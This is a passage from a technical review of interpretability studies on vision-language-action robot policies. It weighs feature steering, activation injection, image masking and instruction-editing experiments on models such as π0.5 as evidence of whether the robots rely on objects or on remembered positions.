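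This $\bar{v}$ is a list of changes in feature strength, so it can raise several features and lower others. While the robot ran, Khan and colleagues added a multiple of $\bar{v}$ to the current strengths and decoded the result back into the stream. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper then stayed open longer.

Feature 4909 was one of the main contributors, and steering it alone also strongly affected the gripper. But about 20 other features changed more weakly at the same time, which is expected when feature directions overlap. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 5 along the first also raises the second one's score by 1.5. A change in behaviour after steering feature 4909 may therefore not be due to that feature alone, and the same is true of F128.

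Some of the effect may also come from the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the gripper direction, because Khan and colleagues replaced Magma's activity with the SAE's decoded output. This error could be large because the SAE was trained on text and never on robot data. The experiment needs a comparison in which the SAE is in place but the steering strength is zero. If the gripper also stays open longer in that condition, part of the apparent steering effect comes from inserting the SAE.

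The study covers only one simulated task and one choice between two actions. It doesn't report how often the robot got the carrot onto the plate, which matters because a gripper that stays open can't carry a carrot. A stronger demonstration would open the gripper at a chosen moment, such as when the carrot is above the plate, and leave the rest of the movement unchanged.

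## What browsing features does not show about why a robot acts

A feature that fires whenever the robot reaches for the alphabet soup may represent the soup or the spot where the can always stands, and the episodes in which it fires most strongly look the same either way. Steering may not separate the two interpretations, because a robot that moves towards the soup also moves towards the spot. Someone can tell them apart by moving the can and seeing whether the robot picks it up or closes its gripper at the old spot.

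Grant and colleagues tried to separate the object from its place without using features. Their method, activation injection, overwrites a policy's activity in one episode with activity recorded in another.

### Replaying one task in another scene

The researchers first let the policy complete a source task and save its activity at every timestep. They then start a destination task in a different scene. At each timestep $t$, they replace the activity $h$ of a chosen layer $\ell$ with the recording:

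$$h^{\text{dst}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{src}}_{\ell,t}.$$

In the main test on π0.5, they did this at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all 50 action tokens. The camera images and the instruction still came from the destination task. They reasoned that if the recorded activity represents a task such as "pick up the soup", the policy should carry out that task with the objects in the new scene, but if it represents a path, the robot should follow that path regardless of the objects there.

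π0.5 followed the source task's motion in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes and completed the destination task in only 2.6 per cent. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", which are stored movements tied to positions in the workspace.

The choice of layers weakens this conclusion. The injection overwrites the output of layer 17, which is the last of the expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). Whatever the expert takes from the new images can affect the motion only through that output, so the policy couldn't apply a concept to the new scene even if it had one.

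The flow-matching rule shows what happens instead. In the source episode, the ten refinement steps led from random noise $\epsilon^{\text{src}}$ to the action chunk $A^{\text{src}}$, so together they added $A^{\text{src}} - \epsilon^{\text{src}}$. With the same activity in the last layer, the expert takes the same ten steps again, but from new noise $\epsilon^{\text{dst}}$:

$$A^{\text{inj}} = A^{\text{src}} + (\epsilon^{\text{dst}} - \epsilon^{\text{src}}).$$

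Grant and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. They also confirm that the injected policy outputs exactly the source's actions if they reuse the source's noise. The injection is therefore a playback of recorded commands, with some added noise in the simulated tests. A playback follows the old path regardless of why the policy chose it, so the result would have been the same if π0.5 had found the soup by looking for it.

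Playback also explains why the amount of fine-tuning data made no difference. Grant and colleagues repeated the test on versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on 10, 30 and 100 per cent of the episodes, and the robot followed the injected motion in all 54 rollouts with each version.

A weaker injection gives a more gradual result. The researchers mixed the recorded activity with the policy's own in 35 rollouts per setting. With a recorded share of 25 per cent, 4 rollouts followed the source and 19 completed the destination task. At 50 per cent, 34 followed the source. These shares understate the recording's influence because the mixing happens at two successive layers. At the 50 per cent setting, the mixing after layer 16 replaces half of the policy's own activity, and the mixing after layer 17 replaces half of what remains, so the recording supplies about 75 per cent of everything written up to layer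 16. At the 25 per cent setting, it supplies about 44 per cent. Simply mixing two sets of commands would produce roughly the same switch between the two settings.

### What counts as following the source

To decide which task the robot is following, Grant and colleagues compare its action $a^{\text{inj}}_t$ with the actions from normal episodes of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a^{\text{inj}}_t, a^{\text{src}}_t) - \cos(a^{\text{inj}}_t, a^{\text{dst}}_t).$$

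A positive value means the action points more in the source's direction. The headline rates exclude near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The next table shows how the results change with near-ties included and, for some policies, when the comparison uses the hand's velocity instead of the commanded action.

| Policy | Near-ties excluded | Near-ties included | Measure with near-ties included | Destination task completed |
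|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | action | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | action | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | hand velocity | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | hand velocity | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | classification of whole episodes | 0.0% |

The choice matters most for X-VLA and GR00T. On X-VLA, 60 per cent of steps are near-ties when the comparison uses actions. Including them lowers the rate from 99.8 to 39.5 per cent, so almost none of them can be closer to the source. GR00T's hand moved more like the source in only 6.7 per cent of cases, yet the robot never completed the destination task, so the injection seems to have disrupted its movement more than redirected it. Grant and colleagues advise comparing policies only within one measure. The chart on their older project page mixes measures by putting OpenVLA-OFT's 77.9 per cent, which includes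 near-ties, next to X-VLA's 99.8 per cent, which excludes them.

SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is the average of two experiments. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6 per cent, and injection into its vision-language part gave 25.6 per cent. The hook on SmolVLA also replaces only what the MLP adds to the stream, so the policy keeps more of its own activity than π0.5 does. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA interleaves its two parts, but the weaker intervention could explain some of the gap.

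Even a high rate does not guarantee that the robot performed the source task. When the researchers injected the recorded timesteps in shuffled order, π0.5 still counted as following the source in 87 per cent of 54 rollouts, compared with 100 per cent in the correct order. A robot given the steps of a grasp in random order is unlikely to grasp anything, so the measure evidently detects a general resemblance to the source's actions as well as the path.

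A stricter measure compares the shapes of whole paths and allows for differences in speed. By this measure, the hand's path was closer to the source in 87 per cent of 338 episodes on π0.5. The share was 91 per cent in the Goal suite but 46 per cent in LIBERO-10, which supplied 24 of the episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute the low figure to injected rollouts that ended early, because a short path can resemble a shorter destination path by chance.

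### Moving the blocks under a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a physical UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the model then succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts at those tasks. They tested the injection on two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. They reused the source's starting noise because the arm followed the recording only weakly without it.

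The table shows how often the arm performed the injected task instead of the one in the instruction.

| Condition | Block task injected, toy task instructed | Toy task injected, block task instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all eight failures with the soft toy, the arm first reached for the toy and turned to something else only after the toy slipped from its grasp.

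The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the old position. When the two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. A shift of about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

Playing back commands would have the same result, so the 50 trials don't show that the policy itself had stored the position. The comparison without injection is more informative, because the uninjected policy reached for the object in its new position when the researchers gave it the source task's instruction. They give no count for this condition, but it suggests that π0.5 on this robot could locate a moved object. They also report that after the recording ended, the arm went through fragments of its trained tasks at the positions used in training. If this happened often, it would be evidence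 of stored positions, although the injection had by then put the arm in unusual situations.

One objection to any injection is that the activity is unnatural because it belongs to a different scene, so the policy might default to some familiar movement. Grant and colleagues found that injected vectors in layer 16 were on average 47 units from the centre of normal activity, compared with 18 for normal vectors, on a scale that accounts for how much each direction usually varies.

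Their reply relies on a control in which they replaced the recorded vector at each pass with a random one of equal length, which is at least as far from normal. The robot's actions were closer to the source in 45.5 per cent of 200 simulated rollouts, about what chance would give. On the UR10e, the random vectors made the arm move incoherently. The control shows that the content of the recording matters, not just the size of the disturbance. It doesn't rule out playback, because random vectors contain no recorded commands to play back.

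Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the stored path might depend on the scene instead of the robot's workspace. The policy might have learned "20 centimetres left of the stove" rather than a fixed point in front of its base. They suggest shifting the whole simulated world to distinguish the two, but did not try it. The policy would have to run without injection in the last layer, since a playback would repeat the same commands in either case. In LIBERO, those commands are changes in the hand's position rather than absolute coordinates, so a playback that starts ten centimetres further left also ends about ten centimetres further left.

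The physical trials cover one robot, one policy and one pair of tasks. All comparisons between policies come from simulation.

### Moved objects and no injection

Tests that only move the objects are better evidence about the policy's own choice of target. LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO by Zhou and colleagues (2025), includes such tests. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, small changes in position reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and the original π0 to zero on all tasks. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 92–98 per cent, depending on the suite, to 8–38 per cent.

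These failures could occur because the policy moves to memorised positions, or because it detects the object in its new position but can't perform a grasp it was never trained on there. π0.5's remaining successes are hard to explain if it only repeats memorised paths, unless some of the shifts were tiny. Measuring where the gripper closes would help separate these explanations and requires no access to the network. Closing at the old position suggests a memorised position, while closing a few centimetres from the moved object suggests imprecise control.

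Other results give the stored-place explanation some support. According to Grant and colleagues, Quanyi Li (2026) found that the original π0 associates object names with the places where the demonstrations put them. Grant and colleagues also found a LIBERO-10 task in which π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive group, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the groups on either side. X-VLA also failed from all 25 layouts, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of them, so the layouts were solvable and the problem lay in how particular policies handled them.

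### Drift in the image encoder

A policy might also miss a moved object because fine-tuning has damaged its vision. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on only 80 or 100 demonstrations per task and found that it became "locked in" to the objects and places in those demonstrations. They attribute much of this to drift in the image encoder. As its weights move away from their pretrained values, the encoder loses information about objects and positions that is not needed to reproduce the demonstrations.

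To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's weights $\theta_v$ move away from their pretrained values $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In a simulated task of putting a moka pot on a stove, when the pot stood outside the area used in training, the policy succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts without the penalty and 16 of 20 with it. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

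This result is hard to reconcile with a policy that can only store positions, because the demonstrations were the same in both cases. But drift alone doesn't explain the failures either. When Huang and colleagues froze the encoder completely to prevent drift, only 7 of 20 attempts succeeded. The encoder apparently has to adapt somewhat to the new task without losing what it learned before.

The penalty also failed to restore instructions about place. After training only on "put right cup to box", the policy was told to take the left cup, and it succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. Huang and colleagues then added a second method at run time. At each refinement step they compute two velocities from the same images, $v^-$ with the trained instruction and $v^+$ with the new one, and exaggerate the difference:

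$$v = v^- + w\,(v^+ - v^-).$$

In an invented example, the trained instruction gives a velocity of 1.0 to the right and the new instruction gives 0.8, so the new instruction has some effect but the arm still moves right. With $w = 10$, the velocity becomes 1.0 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1.0, and the arm moves left. The real policy took the left cup in 14 of 20 attempts with both methods, and in none with the second method alone, so the difference between the two velocities was apparently useful only when the encoder had kept its knowledge. The new instruction reached the expert, but the habit from training outweighed it.

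Grant and colleagues dispute the explanation based on vision. They argue that their policies' grounding is intact and that the fault must lie later, in the action pathway, because classifiers can identify the type of instruction from the network's activity with over 99 per cent accuracy. However, the classifiers could be this accurate even if the encoder no longer represented the soup's position. The two groups also fine-tuned on different data, and both could be right about their own policies. Fitting a linear observer like those of Buurmeijer and colleagues to the object's position, then testing it with the object moved, would show whether the position can still be read from the network's activity when the policy fails.

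### Which parts of the image affect the action

Another way to find out what a policy relies on is to change parts of its camera images. *Embodied Interpretability* does this with π0.5 by blurring random patches and predicting the action again. The importance of patch $i$ is the average change in the action over the trials that blurred it:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{k\in K_i}\lVert \hat a_k - a\rVert_2^2.$$

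Here $K_i$ is the set of those trials, $\hat a_k$ is the action predicted in trial $k$, and $a$ is the action predicted from the original image. The researchers used 100 random masks per image. They then calculated how much of the most important tenth of the image showed things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects.

This share had a correlation of −0.77 with success across 41 simulated tasks, each repeated with five random seeds, so π0.5 tended to fail more often on tasks where it depended more on irrelevant regions. But 18 of the tasks were in the fine-tuning data and 23 were not. A task's unfamiliarity could both lower success and make the policy's attention to the image less orderly, without either causing the other. Separate correlations for the familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be more informative.

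The measure also can't detect reliance on a remembered place, because it counts the table as relevant. A policy that looks at the soup can's usual spot on the table would get a good score. Blurring that spot while the can is there blurs the can too, so the result doesn't show which one the policy relies on. A better test would move the can first, then blur the can and the empty spot separately.

Tests of whether a policy relies on part of an image can give different results depending on how that part is hidden. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of π0.5 and OpenVLA, reports success rates on ten tasks with parts of the image altered. Replacing the robot with background gave an average success rate of 63.2 per cent, while painting it black gave 97.8 per cent, probably because a black silhouette still shows where the arm is. Replacing the arm but leaving the gripper visible gave 93.2 per cent. The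 policy evidently uses the sight of its own gripper, which a test with only black paint would have missed. Blurring may also hide too little.

### Instructions that the policy encodes but may not use

Like a feature page, the classifiers that identify types of instruction show only that information exists in a network. *Embodied Interpretability* points out that the network may not use that information.

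Grant and colleagues compared what the policies encode about their instructions with what the robots do. They tried an empty instruction, a command not to do the task, advice about movement such as "move slowly", a changed object name, and an instruction that changed partway through. When they told π0.5 "do not" followed by the task, it did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials, compared with 86.7 per cent with the ordinary instruction.

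The policy didn't obey the word "not", but it may still have used the rest of the instruction, which named the right task. Robot demonstrations normally pair an instruction with the movement that carries it out, so the policy has probably never had to learn what "not" means. A classifier could recognise instructions like this one from that word alone.

For π0.5, the paper reports the classifier's 99.3 per cent result for the backbone, and the project page places it at layer 17. If the classifier reads that layer's output, it reads activity that the action expert never receives. Earlier layers may contain the same information, but the score at layer 17 can't show that the expert uses it.

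Testing with empty instructions shows more directly how much language matters. Each cell below shows success with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

| Policy | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% |
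| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | not given |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | not given | not given |

The four policies with results for both Object and Goal do much worse in the Goal suite, where the scene fits several tasks. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies use language only when the scene leaves the goal open. SmolVLA fits this conclusion less well, because it fails every time even in the Object suite. An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may cause some of the failures instead of the missing information. The π0.5 and SmolVLA figures are based on 500 episodes per suite, but each task always started from the same layout, so the figures are less certain than they would be with varied layouts.

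Changing only the object's name had little effect on where π0.5's hand ended up. The name accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in final position in 220 Object rollouts and 2 per cent in 180 Goal rollouts, and neither effect was distinguishable from chance. But when the researchers gave the policy the complete instruction for another Goal task, its success at the original task fell from 91.5 per cent to zero. Perhaps π0.5 recognises whole familiar instructions better than it combines their words. If so, a feature that fires on "soup" may help identify a familiar command without determining what the robot looks for.

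Grant and colleagues also tried a small swap inside the action expert. Using 20 of the 1,024 numbers in layer 17, they could identify which of four tasks the robot was doing 72 per cent of the time. Replacing these 20 numbers with those from another task didn't switch the robot to that task. It still completed its own task every time for three pairs of tasks and in 67 per cent of attempts for a fourth. The policy may not use the task information in these numbers, or the swap may have been too small to change anything. Replacing 15 numbers associated with the direction of movement had equally little effect, even though the policy must use the direction of movement somewhere.

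### Restoring a missing instruction

Editing the vision-language backbone produced a different result. The X-VLA test that replaced the instruction with filler words was part of a larger experiment on five policies, in scenes where several tasks were possible. Grant and colleagues left the images unchanged and edited one layer of the backbone to restore the activity that the true instruction produces. On four of the five policies, the robot again did the intended task.

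| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Best edit | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Random edit of the same size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
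| Edit from another task | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the best edit replaced the activity at the instruction's positions. For the other three policies, it added the average difference in activity between the true instruction and the filler, separately at each position. On π0.5, even adding a single direction to every instruction token at layer 2 was enough in 113 of 150 episodes. An earlier attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed, which suggests that the policy uses the instruction in its early layers.

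These results are much stronger evidence than the classifier results that the policies use the information they encode about the instruction. They also show that SAE features can represent a goal the policy can use. Grant and colleagues built a direction from 32 features of a per-token SAE at backbone layer 5 of π0.5. It restored the task in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for a direction taken from the raw activity at the same layer. A user who looked at the page for one of those 32 features would see only a small part of the goal.

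The researchers computed the edits from successful rollouts in the same scene, so the edits restore a task that the policy already knows there. The researchers didn't test whether an edit can override a competing instruction. When they used an edit from another task, they counted successes at the chosen task. Counting how often the robot did the other task would show more clearly whether the edit selects a goal.

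This kind of edit would also be a better test of whether the instruction refers to the soup or to its spot than injection in the expert's last layers, because the images and the expert could still determine the movement. The researchers could restore "pick up the soup" in a scene where they had moved the can. If the robot reached for the can, the restored goal would refer to the object, but if it reached for the empty spot, the policy would be linking the instruction to a place. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, *VLA-Trace* finds that policies connect their actions to the visible scene but struggle with the details of instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) investigates the question by tracing changed instructions through the action-generating parts of π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7.

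### General features and remembered places

The general features in Dr. VLA are evidence that some features in π0.5 aren't tied to a particular place. Swann and colleagues describe F128, F1902 and the other two highlighted LIBERO features as independent of the scene and the target object. F128 fires above mugs, bowls and cans in many positions, so it can't represent one spot on one table.

DROID feature F165 is more informative because of when it fires by mistake. It fires when the target object is visible between the gripper's open jaws, but also early in some episodes, when the gripper happens to pass over other objects before the task begins. A feature for a remembered grasp position should stay off in those moments. F165 seems to respond to the sight of an object between the jaws, whether or not the robot is about to grasp it.

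But a policy can have both general features and remembered places. π0.5 could use F128 for every grasp while other activity, perhaps spread over some of the many memorised features, determines where it goes. F128's page would look the same whether or not the policy had stored a destination.

Steering F128 in a changed scene could show whether the robot relies on sight or memory. In the soup task, Swann and colleagues found that steering made the robot hover above the can, but they don't report moving the can. If the can were moved ten centimetres, a steered robot that relies on sight should still hover above it, while one that relies on memory should hover above the can's usual place. The same test would work for F1902 with the basket moved five centimetres to the left.
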